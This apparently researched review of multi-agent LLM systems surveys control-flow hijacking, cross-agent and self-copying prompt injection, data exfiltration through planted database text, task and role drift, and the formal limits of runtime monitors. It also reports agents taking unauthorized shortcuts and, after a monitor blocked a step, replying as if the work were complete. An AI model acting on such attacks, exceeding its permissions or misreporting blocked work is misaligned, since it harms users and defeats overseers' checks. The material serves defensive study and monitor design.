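Malla and Siby's user had asked for online fixes to be applied, so following the forum post was closer to the assigned task than running a strange file. Their tests also covered only one team structure, in a simulated web. Success rates for other attacks are quite different. In the October 2026 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which used five models of differing capability, attacks on undefended teams succeeded 12.9% of the time. Since neither group repeated the 2025 attack, these figures do not measure how much safer a given AutoGen team would be with a current model. Still, the results show that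 better models have not removed the problem, and that a model's resistance when working alone can be a poor guide to how a team built on it will behave.

### Is this different from prompt injection?

Triedman and colleagues argue that hijacking is a separate class of attack from prompt injection. They say prompt injection targets one agent's reasoning, while hijacking targets the coordination between agents through the status information they exchange. They also cite the near-zero results for older injections.

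Later authors mostly treat control-flow hijacking as a form of injection. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a 2025 set of demonstrations from a security company, describes it as "a variant of prompt injection" aimed at control flow. Peters-Gill and colleagues keep the term "control-flow hijacking" but describe their own attack as an injection that crosses from one agent to another. Paul and Nandy's *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists four categories of prompt injection, including attacks through agents' messages and attacks on the orchestrator.

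The later authors have the better case. A false error report fits the definition of prompt injection because it is planted text that works when an agent treats it as an instruction. The failure of three old templates shows only that those templates were weak, and a different wording might have done better without a fake status report. Paul and Nandy found that injections through tool results succeeded more often (43%) than those through agents' messages (31%) or against the orchestrator (28%). They used 2024 models, refined the attacks that failed at first and reported the highest rate among three models, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

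Two other results suggest that the attack does not depend on misleading an orchestrator. In the 2025 web test, AutoGen was most vulnerable with fixed rotation, where no model chooses the next agent. Malla and Siby's false remedy also worked on single agents, which have no other agents to mislead, in as many as 75% of runs with GPT-5.2.

Having several agents still matters, because it gives an attacker ways around defences that would hold for each agent separately. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system with a database agent and an email agent under one orchestrator. Access controls kept private records, including social security numbers, from users without permission. However, an attacker without permission could leave text in a public table and wait for someone with permission to ask an ordinary question. The planted text then led the database agent to fetch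 the private records and the orchestrator to have them emailed out, without any tool call exceeding the permissions that applied to it.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, using 20 versions of the attack. In half of the versions, the attacker did not know how the database was organized. No version succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, but each of the other four models was vulnerable to at least one.

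The applicant experiment is stronger evidence of this because Peters-Gill and colleagues had protected each of the three agents with a defence that stops untrusted data from changing an agent's plan. The defence failed at the notification agent because it treated the orchestrator's whole request as trusted, including the planted sentence.

Some attacks also work only against systems with more than one agent. Malla and Siby used two web pages to make a pair of agents delegate work back and forth until the run crashed. Across all test conditions, the attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded with Sonnet 4.6, which usually flagged the second request as suspicious. In most of those runs, however, the agent had already told the first site its role in the team.

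Trail of Bits' demonstrations, built on Google's Agent Development Kit, show why a check attached to one agent is easy to bypass. In one, a security check examined text from the web but missed an instruction in the link the user supplied. In another, a page caused an agent to store a false user preference, and the hijacking happened only when the user later asked about a different page. The company recommends putting security checks in the orchestration layer, independent of any model's judgement.

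### Injections that copy themselves

Some planted text also instructs an agent to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that such text can spread from agent to agent. GPT-4o ignored more of these attacks than GPT-3.5 did, but carried them out more effectively once compromised.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. The agents have different owners and no common orchestrator, but they can meet in shared chat channels. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on an isolated laboratory network, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. A trial counted as a success only if the attack survived a restart, ran the attacker's code and spread to another agent. Some agents blocked the code but still passed on the text, so blocking execution alone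 did not stop the spread.

OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

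## How runs go wrong without an attacker

*Drift* is a departure from the assigned task, role or limits during a run, with no attacker involved. The AutoGen agents that found a hostile file by accident had already drifted by exploring a folder nobody had asked about. Filters for planted text cannot prevent drift, because it can happen without any planted text.

A run drifts when it starts pursuing something the user didn't ask for. In the applicant task, the orchestrator would drift if it went on to rank the applicants and invite the best one to an interview, even if it did both well. Sending the summary to the wrong Julie would be a mistake but not drift, because the run would still be pursuing the user's request. Agents can also pass errors to each other without drifting. If the database agent reported five years' experience as fifteen, the orchestrator would put the wrong figure in its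 summary while still doing what the user asked.

In hijacking, an outsider's text redirects the run, which doesn't happen in drift. But either can make an agent take the same action, such as emailing a stranger. To tell them apart, an investigator needs provenance, the record of which earlier messages and tool results influenced the action.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In a team, this can mean that an agent puts its own role's objective first. The drift builds up through actions that each look plausible at the time, so it is hard to catch during a run.

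### Signs that a program can check

An agent may make tool calls that its task does not justify. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the only contact record the agent needs. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for material to improve the draft. Each test task in the paper came with a list of unauthorized calls, and a program checked the agent's calls against that list by name and arguments. A deployed system has no such list for a request that nobody anticipated.

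For role drift, Paduraru and colleagues propose a contract (Uᵢ, Oᵢ) for each agent i. Uᵢ is the set of actions the agent may take, and Oᵢ contains its obligations, such as citing sources. The agent's drift score is the share of its actions that fall outside Uᵢ:

Dᵢ = (agent i's actions outside Uᵢ) / (all of agent i's actions)

If a reviewing agent is not allowed to edit files but makes one edit in ten actions, its score is 0.1. The score would not reflect a reviewer rewriting the code in a message, because sending messages is part of its job. The obligations would have to cover that case.

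They treat a lack of progress as the sign that a run is failing to stop. They define a quantity Φ that measures the remaining work, for example the total number of unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. If Φ does not fall at any point in a window of w steps, and the run has not ended, the monitor reports a collapse. This test detects a team waiting for an approval that never comes. It would miss a team that kept closing and reopening the same subtask, because Φ would fall once in every cycle. Only the limit on total steps would end that run.

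People also find stalled runs hard to recognize. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed least about repeated or stalled progress, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.374 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that runs the same search a third time may be stuck, or it may be checking whether the result has changed.

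Cho and colleagues instead used their finite-state machines to look for statistical signs of failure. On their best dataset, a risk score based on features of the machines ranked the failing run higher in about 94% of pairs of one failing and one passing run. For SWE-agent, a monitor could flag some failing runs well before they finished. These scores predict failure of any kind, so a high score does not mean that the agent has drifted.

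### An untested framework for assurance

In March 2026, Paduraru and colleagues published a framework with checks for termination, invariants and the stability of roles. It records each run as a series of typed steps, with provenance, and tests the steps against *contracts*, which are yes-or-no conditions on one step or on the trajectory so far. When a run breaks a contract, developers can find the first step that broke it in the record and replay the run from saved inputs.

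To make runs terminate, the framework combines the progress test with a step limit. It expresses invariants, such as the rule that verification must come before side effects, as contracts. To keep roles stable, it gives each agent a fixed set of permitted services and parameters, and a mediator can allow, rewrite or block each external action. The framework also gives each agent a trust score based on its recent conduct. An agent with a low score can have its permissions reduced or its work sent to a verifier, although the researchers say the score is not a security guarantee.

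The paper proposes testing a system by searching for the smallest disturbance that makes it break a contract, such as a delayed tool result or a reordered memory. It reports no experiments and describes the full empirical study as ongoing. The framework shows how to state these properties precisely enough for a program to check them, but the paper gives no evidence of how often the checks would catch drift or block legitimate work.

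### The main count of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used account of what goes wrong. Its latest version covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, Magentic-One and AG2. The runs used GPT-4 series models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama.

Human experts read a sample of the runs and developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, called MAST. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set of runs. Measured against the experts' labels, o1 had an accuracy of 94% and a Cohen's κ of 0.77, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

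| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), leaving the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

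Trouble with stopping, meaning repeated steps and missed stopping conditions, makes up 28% of the labelled failures, compared with 1.5% for disobeying a role. Not all of these failures are drift, because an agent can disobey a specification through a single mistake, and a failed verification may only let an earlier error through.

The percentages are shares of failures, so they do not give the chance that a run will fail. They also depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers chose. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks on the handoffs between agents, notes that the percentages changed between revisions of the original paper. This may explain why other publications quote different ones.

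Later studies have applied the taxonomy to newer systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used it to examine failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. On software-repair tasks, verification failures were common with or without consultation. When the agent did not control when it consulted, it ignored the advice in many of the failed runs. Such failures were less prominent on customer-service tasks. Adding a second model can therefore introduce failures that a lone agent could not have.

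*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some MAST failure modes, including step repetition and loss of conversation history, do not apply to such teams, because those modes assume a shared process. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in different ways, and that failing runs often finish without an error signal. Model judges also disagreed about the causes of failures, even when given the same evidence.

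These studies support the broad categories, but their tasks and systems differ too much from the original ones to show whether each category's share of failures has changed. The 2025 categories are still useful as a list of failures to look for, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often each kind will occur in a team of agents built on current models.

### Measurements of drift

The most dramatic figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which compared each system's later behaviour with its first 20 interactions. The comparison used an index of 12 measures, including tool choice, output length and agreement between agents. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Simulated task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones.

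Rath obtained these figures from a simulation, not by running teams of agents. The simulation's parameters also determined which outputs counted as correct, so the results show what follows from its assumptions. The index measures change from early behaviour rather than departure from the task, so a team that misunderstood its instructions from the start could score as perfectly stable, while one that found a better method could appear to drift.

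In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to generate 200 conversations. Three larger models judged by majority vote whether a turn had strayed from the task, strayed from the agent's role or relied on out-of-date information. In a check of 200 turns, people agreed with the judges 89.5% of the time. The study includes 14,832 labelled turns. These are presumably only some of the total, because 200 conversations of the stated length, more than 100 turns each, should contain over 20,000.

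The researchers then measured how closely the model's internal activations matched patterns representing the task, the role and the current state of the work. The average similarity was 0.81 on coherent turns and 0.43 on drifted ones. The three kinds of failure also tended to occur together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.78. This comparison does not show how quickly drift grows, because it does not separate early turns from late ones.

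On a separate benchmark of long conversations, teams that relied only on prompts to stay in role scored 69% to 74% for role consistency. With the researchers' own method, which adjusts the model's internal activations before it produces each word, scores rose to 89% to 94%. In a test of whether agents kept to their permissions, the violation rate was 9.3% under a system that gave each agent a declared scope and 6.8% under the researchers' method. Developers can use the method only with models whose activations they can read and change.

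These scores make role drift look far more common than the 1.5% in Cemri and colleagues' count, but they measure how well agents keep to their roles, whereas the 1.5% is a share of labelled failures. The newer tests also relied mainly on small models.

In a pilot analysis in *ATC* (2026), the more an agent's output drifted from its own role, the more it tended to resemble another agent's work (r = 0.76). One proposed explanation is that the shared conversation keeps growing while the role prompt stays the same, so the agent sees more and more examples of other agents' work. Later agents may then accept the out-of-role output as valid.

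Drift can pass from one model to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested models in a simulated stock market, with the goal of maximizing a fund's profits. Most recent models kept to the goal under direct pressure to abandon it. But when given transcripts in which weaker agents had already drifted, they often continued the drift. This is a problem for teams that combine cheap and expensive models, because the stronger model may have to continue from the weaker one's transcript.

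Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence on recent models, although they mostly tested single agents. They ran 13 models on 648 synthetic tasks. Each task could be completed by a permitted route but also offered an unauthorized shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks, the Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took unauthorized actions in 43% to 61% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks, but only 40% without unauthorized actions. Llama 4 Maverick took unauthorized actions in only 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of its tasks.

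Most of this overreach was avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks, at least one of the eight models completed the task cleanly. The rates do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tool results to make the shortcuts look useful and kept a task only if models took the shortcuts in trial runs. The most common violation was collecting too much data early in the run, so agents can exceed their limits without a long conversation first weakening those limits.

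Sonnet 4.6's results also show that completing a task is a poor sign of staying within its limits. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) found a similar problem when training systems of several modules on final results alone. Accuracy improved, but a module meant to divide a question into parts began putting the answer into the parts. Although this drift happened during training rather than within a run, a test of final accuracy would miss both problems.

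### Whether agents keep to earlier constraints

An agent may also break a rule that is still in its transcript. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* with single agents carrying out procurement plans. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and changed what others depended on. The opening instructions were to perform each step only once unless the user explicitly ordered it again.

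The researchers varied how the agent learned which steps were finished, blocked or cancelled. One version had only the transcript. Another added an accurate checklist at every turn. A third added a direct instruction, for example that the requested step was already done. The fourth also had a runtime monitor that refused to record a forbidden step. The table shows Qwen3-235B's success rates on ten-step plans, each from 128 runs.

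| What the agent received | Without reasoning at each turn | With reasoning at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% |
| Direct instruction | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 95% |

A single error made the whole run count as a failure, so a rate of 38% does not mean the agent got most turns wrong. The most common error was repeating a finished step. In one run, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent acknowledged that the checklist marked this step as done, then did it again.

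Reasoning narrowed the gaps, and the differences between neighbouring rows in the last column are not statistically significant. But on more complicated 15-step plans, the reasoning agent succeeded 63% of the time with the transcript alone and 93% with enforcement. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made no errors in 32 runs with reasoning and the transcript alone, so capable models can sometimes follow a rule without outside help.

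The result matters for frameworks such as AutoGen because they usually keep the state of a task as text. Magentic-One's task ledger, for instance, helps only if the orchestrator's model acts on it. Zhang and colleagues did not test teams of agents, in which one agent may read a constraint that another has to obey.

Enforcement worked well when a program could decide from the recorded state whether a step was allowed. On an airline customer-service benchmark, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It worked less well when the monitor had to interpret free text. In 64 procurement runs, success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78% after another model reworded the users' requests, because the monitor sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. On a benchmark where agents had to recognize when an intended action was due, enforcing the monitor's judgement reduced a smaller model's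 success rate from 63% to 55%.

Blocking an action also did not ensure that the agent reported it correctly. The monitor refused 86 attempts by the smaller model to record a step, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply implied that the work was complete. When the agent received notice of each refusal within the same turn, none of its 89 replies after a refusal gave that false impression.

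## What a trajectory-level guarantee is and which ones can be enforced

Zhang, Kweon and Han's monitor could block a repeated step because, when the agent proposed it, the record already showed that it was forbidden. A rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed is different, because a monitor can never determine that the confirmation isn't coming. Computer scientists worked out this difference long before language-model agents existed, and it limits what a framework such as AutoGen could guarantee.

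### Policies and bad prefixes

A *policy* is a stated rule about which trajectories are allowed. A *trajectory-level guarantee* is an assurance that no run, or no more than a stated share of runs, breaks a given policy. In the applicant task, one policy might be "never send applicant data outside the company" and another might be "Julie eventually gets her summary".

If the notification agent emails the data to a stranger, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. The sequence of actions up to and including that email is a *bad prefix*, a beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed trajectory. A policy is a *safety property* if every trajectory that breaks it has a bad prefix. Safety in this technical sense need not concern harm, so a rule that requests be served in the order they arrive is also a safety property.

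A *liveness property*, such as the policy about Julie's summary, requires something to happen eventually. No matter how long the run has gone without the summary, the agent could still send it, so the policy has no bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions. They treat a trajectory as an endless sequence, in which a program that stops simply repeats its final state. For a policy P:

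- P is a safety property if, for every trajectory σ that breaks P, there is a number i such that every trajectory with the same first i steps as σ also breaks P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that αβ satisfies P.

They also proved that any policy that judges trajectories one at a time is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Send Julie the summary, and contact nobody else before her" combines a ban on contacting others first (safety) with a requirement that the summary eventually goes out (liveness). A monitor may be able to enforce the ban but not the requirement.

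Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If Julie must get her summary within ten steps, then any ten steps without it are a bad prefix. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' tool calls against formal rules, treats rules with a step limit as enforceable during a run. It checks "eventually" rules only after the run has ended, when it is too late to prevent a violation.

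### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Developers and researchers use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is a low failure rate in tests. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested a monitor that relied on a small model's judgement. The monitor reduced successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls to do so. This result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle attacks outside the test.

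A statistical bound applies to future runs only if they resemble the runs used to calculate it. One example is Cho and colleagues' formula for how many recorded runs are enough to reveal every transition. Ray points out that a monitor can meet a bound on unsafe runs by blocking everything.

Enforcing a stated policy means that a program blocks every action that would break it, whatever the model proposes. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) enforced formal rules on 207 tasks, including airline and retail customer service, with four models. It recorded no violations, while the other methods tested kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations in any setting. The absence of violations is expected, because Soteria's monitor blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation. The share of tasks completed without violations is more informative. Soteria's share was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage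 points higher than the best alternative's, but it was still at most 18.6% on the hardest benchmark.

A proof about the whole system covers both the monitor's decisions and the tools and records that the monitor depends on. The main example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) is a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. Each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that it keeps to these terms, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

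Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one, and that under further assumptions this protects the family's actual money and passport. Their seven assumptions cover matters such as the proof checker, the tool descriptions and the agent's isolation, and none requires the agent to behave well. The construction is for one agent under one contract, so it doesn't yet provide a proof for a team of agents.

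Such work is very recent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, whose main search was in May 2026, found no system that gave formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. Soteria and proof-carrying contracts both appeared in the autumn.

### Schneider's limit on monitors

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved in 2000 that a monitor that watches a single run, and stops it before a violation, can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor knows the steps taken so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it might have done instead. This restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways:

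1. The policy must judge each run by itself, which excludes policies that compare several runs.
2. If the policy forbids a particular beginning, it must forbid every run that starts that way. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. If the policy forbids a run, the violation must show after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some definite point.

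Any policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

Schneider illustrates this with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor into the "file read" state, where it blocks every attempt to send.

Monitors for agents often return an error message instead of ending the run, so that the agent can try something else. Schneider found that allowing this does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

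Such a monitor also can't enforce every safety property. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

But halting the program may not give the user what they wanted. A monitor could enforce the ten-step limit on Julie's summary by refusing any tenth step other than sending it. If the agent never tries to send the summary, the run stops after nine steps without a violation, and Julie gets no summary. Schneider describes a similar problem in electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but a seller who stops there has broken no rule.

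### Edit automata

Schneider's monitors either let an action through or stop the program. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also hold actions back and release them later. They call such a monitor an *edit automaton*. It stores an action while the program continues as if the action had taken place, then carries it out once the whole stored sequence complies with the policy. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

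Suppose a policy requires every run that takes any action to eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding every action until the program requests the audit, then releasing them all. If the program never requests the audit, no actions are released, and the run complies because it took none.

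This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies such a policy exactly when it keeps reaching points where the sequence of actions so far complies. The monitor can release the stored actions at each of these points. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

Ligatti and colleagues judge monitors by two standards. A monitor is *sound* if everything it lets happen complies with the policy. It is *transparent* if it preserves the behaviour of any run that already complied. A monitor that blocks every action is usually sound but not transparent.

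Edit automata depend on the monitor being able to simulate an action before deciding whether to allow it. A monitor cannot do this for an email when the agent needs the reply, because the email must be sent before anyone can answer it. This is a serious limitation for agents, which often need a tool's result before they can choose their next step. In the applicant task, the orchestrator could not write a summary until the database query had run.

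### The email and payments assistant

Ray asks what a monitor can enforce when actions are irreversible. The example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three policies:

- **P1:** Never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **P2:** Never let the total transferred to any recipient in one day exceed a cap.
- **P3:** Send nothing after the user revokes access.

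All three are safety properties. To enforce P2, the monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and day. With a cap of €1,000 and €600 already transferred, it would allow a further transfer of €300 but block one of €500. P3 needs only a record of whether the user has revoked access. P1 is harder to enforce because it depends on whether an email contains personal information, and in practice the monitor must rely on a fallible classifier to detect this. Ray's theorem doesn't address this problem because it assumes that the monitor receives correct answers to a fixed set of such questions.

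The monitor checks each proposed action against the actions already executed, and it cannot undo an action once it has been executed. Ray's version of soundness requires that the executed actions never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency requires the monitor to leave the actions of a compliant run unchanged at every step.

According to the theorem, a monitor can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property, the policy allows at least one trajectory, and the monitor can recognize the policy's bad prefixes. Ray proves this for monitors with a fixed set of control states, some stored values and counters, and extends it to any monitor that a computer can run.

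The proof that such policies are enforceable also describes the monitor, which tracks the actions so far and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. This prevents every violation, because every violation of a safety property starts with a bad prefix. A compliant run contains no bad prefixes, so the monitor never interferes with it.

To prove that nothing else is enforceable, suppose that the policy is not a safety property. Then it forbids some endless trajectory that has no bad prefix, so the actions up to any point could still be the start of an allowed trajectory. Let an agent propose the forbidden trajectory's actions one at a time. At each step, the monitor receives the same actions as it would in some allowed run, so transparency requires it to let the action through. It therefore allows the entire forbidden trajectory, so it is not sound.

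Randomizing the monitor's choices does not help, because it would have to allow every action of a compliant run with probability 1. Letting it replace one action with another does not help either, because no step would justify a replacement.

The argument holds whether the actions come from one agent, a team of agents, or an agent following planted text. The size of the state space therefore does not prevent a monitor from enforcing a safety property on a multi-agent system, provided that this one monitor sees every agent's relevant actions.

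A sound and transparent monitor may still leave the task unfinished, because an agent can keep proposing forbidden actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study of customer-service tasks in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but the agents kept finding other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This is a single study, and Soteria's higher success rates suggest that giving agents a verified fallback plan can help.

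### Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation

Ray uses this policy to show what a monitor cannot enforce when payments are irreversible. Suppose that the agent proposes a payment. The run could continue in either of these ways:

- pay → confirm → nothing more
- pay → nothing more

The policy allows the run with the confirmation and forbids the run without it. But the monitor has to decide on the payment first, when the two runs look identical. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that would have complied, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, it isn't sound, and it can't reverse the payment. Watching for longer doesn't help, because even after a hundred steps without a confirmation, the agent could still send one at the next step.

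An edit automaton avoids the problem by holding the payment until the agent also proposes the confirmation, then releasing both. This works if the agent sends the confirmation, for example as a receipt. If the bank sends it in response to the payment, the confirmation never arrives because the automaton is still holding the payment.

The method also requires that one confirmation can cover all earlier payments, as in Ray's formal version of the policy. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and that the agent always makes a new payment before confirming the previous one. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but one is always outstanding, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release everything. Ligatti and colleagues show that an equivalent policy, for a program that opens and closes several resources, is not a renewal property.

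Developers can enforce a weaker guarantee or use more information than a monitor has. Soteria gets that information from a plan. Before calling any tools, the agent writes out the possible steps as a graph, and an automated verifier checks that the required follow-up actions occur on every path to successful completion. One rule requires the agent to read back each file it writes. Soteria checks for unmet obligations again when the agent finishes, which should catch an agent that declares success too early. But if a run crashes after writing a file and before reading it back, the file would still be unchecked.

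Ciliberto and colleagues use a deadline and let the Airlock act on its own. The Airlock holds the travel agency's fee during the job. If the agent hasn't proved by the deadline that it has met the goal, the Airlock ends the contract and starts a refund. This guarantees that settlement or termination will begin by the deadline, but not that the agent will finish the job or that the payment service will complete the transfer.

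### Checking a policy before using it

Before deploying a policy, developers may also want to check whether it can ever block anything. If its author mistyped the name of a tool, for example, the rule might never apply, and everyone would have a false sense of security. Ray shows that whether a program can always perform this check depends on what the rules are allowed to count.

If a policy can use two counters that go up and down, and can test whether each is zero, then whether a run can break it is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray constructs policies that a run can break only if the simulated program eventually halts. A tool that could always tell whether a policy can be broken would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

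A monitor can still enforce these policies. It simulates one step of the program for each action and blocks the action that would make the program halt. The only limitation is that the developer cannot find out in advance whether the monitor will ever block an action.

The question becomes decidable if counters can only go up, each is compared only with fixed numbers, and the rule for one recipient depends only on that recipient's record. The analysis is then finite because the program can treat all totals above a cap as the same, and because recipients do not affect each other, so checking one of them is enough. The analysis may still take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the policy.

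P2 and P3 fit within these limits, as do rate limits and rules that require a login before access. A daily cap also fits, because the monitor can start a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one. A rule that one recipient may never receive more than another does not fit, because it compares two counters.

A monitor cannot enforce a policy if no program can recognize its bad prefixes. For example, a ban on starting any program that would run forever is a safety property, since the violation occurs when the program starts. But no monitor can enforce this ban both soundly and transparently, because that would require solving the halting problem. If an agent can run code, a monitor can block its network access but cannot predict everything an arbitrary program will do.

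### What enforcement assumes

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what a machine-checked proof establishes from what must be true for the proof to apply to a running system. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that the deployed software matches them.

**The policy must be correct.** Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file covers only the operations it defines as sending. If the program has another way to send messages, it can leak the file even when the monitor enforces the rule perfectly.

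Language models often make mistakes when they write policies. On one benchmark that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. He et al. had a model draft their rules, then checked them by hand against each clause of the original policy. This took a few hours and produced 24 to 41 rules per benchmark. When they audited the results, they still found wrong or missing rules, which they corrected.

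**The monitor's facts must be correct.** P2 needs a trustworthy clock, because an agent that could choose the date could start a new day's allowance at any time. Monitors also rely on descriptions of what tools do. Soteria stops the run if a tool's result contradicts its description, but by then the tool has already acted. If a payment service adds a fee that the record omits, spending can exceed the budget while every recorded total stays within it. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that the records match what actually happened.

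**Every relevant action must go through the check.** The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor or its records. To ensure this, Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent in a sandbox with no direct access to the Airlock's files and credentials or to the network, except to reach its model if the contract allows it.

Tools that run code are harder to monitor, because a single approved call can trigger many actions that the monitor doesn't see. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) addresses this by first running each proposed command in a disposable sandbox and recording the requests it makes to the operating system. The monitor then applies the policy to what the command did, so it can detect a network connection made from inside a Python script. A check on AutoGen's Magentic-One team would need this kind of detail at the computer terminal.

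## Why approving each action does not approve the sequence

A monitor that sees every action can still miss a violation if it judges each action by itself. Many agents work under this kind of check, known as per-action authorization, in which a program, a person or another model approves or rejects each tool call. The developer then treats the whole sequence as approved if every call in it was approved. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that actions can each pass the check and still together break a policy that covers the whole task. They call this a *compositional authorization failure*.

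A better monitor can catch some of these failures from the record of a single run, but detecting the others requires comparing two runs.

### Failures visible in one run

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a check of this call alone finds nothing wrong. A reviewer can see the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from and what the user originally asked for.

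People miss such violations too. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Those who also saw the exact details of the call, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps still approved 32.5%. When the prompt stated the combined effect of the steps, volunteers approved 24.2%, though the difference between this and the 32.5% approved with the full log could be due to chance.

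A program that remembers earlier steps can do much better. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 89% of the 120 violations in a test. When it could block actions, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B did something unauthorized in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Without its record of earlier steps, the monitor detected 20% of violations spread over several steps, down from 86%.

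Pandey and colleagues tested a similar failure with a calendar agent built on Qwen3-30B. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed the limit. The researchers ran the agent 60 times with each of three arrangements:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
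| Adds up disclosures and blocks any that exceed the limit | 0 of 60 |

The zero is unsurprising for the same reason as Soteria's perfect record. The guard also blocked none of the harmless runs in two control groups of 60. The middle row is the more useful result, since adding a check on each action made no measurable difference, because no single disclosure conflicted with the purpose. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the rate of 22 in 60 is weak evidence about agents in general.

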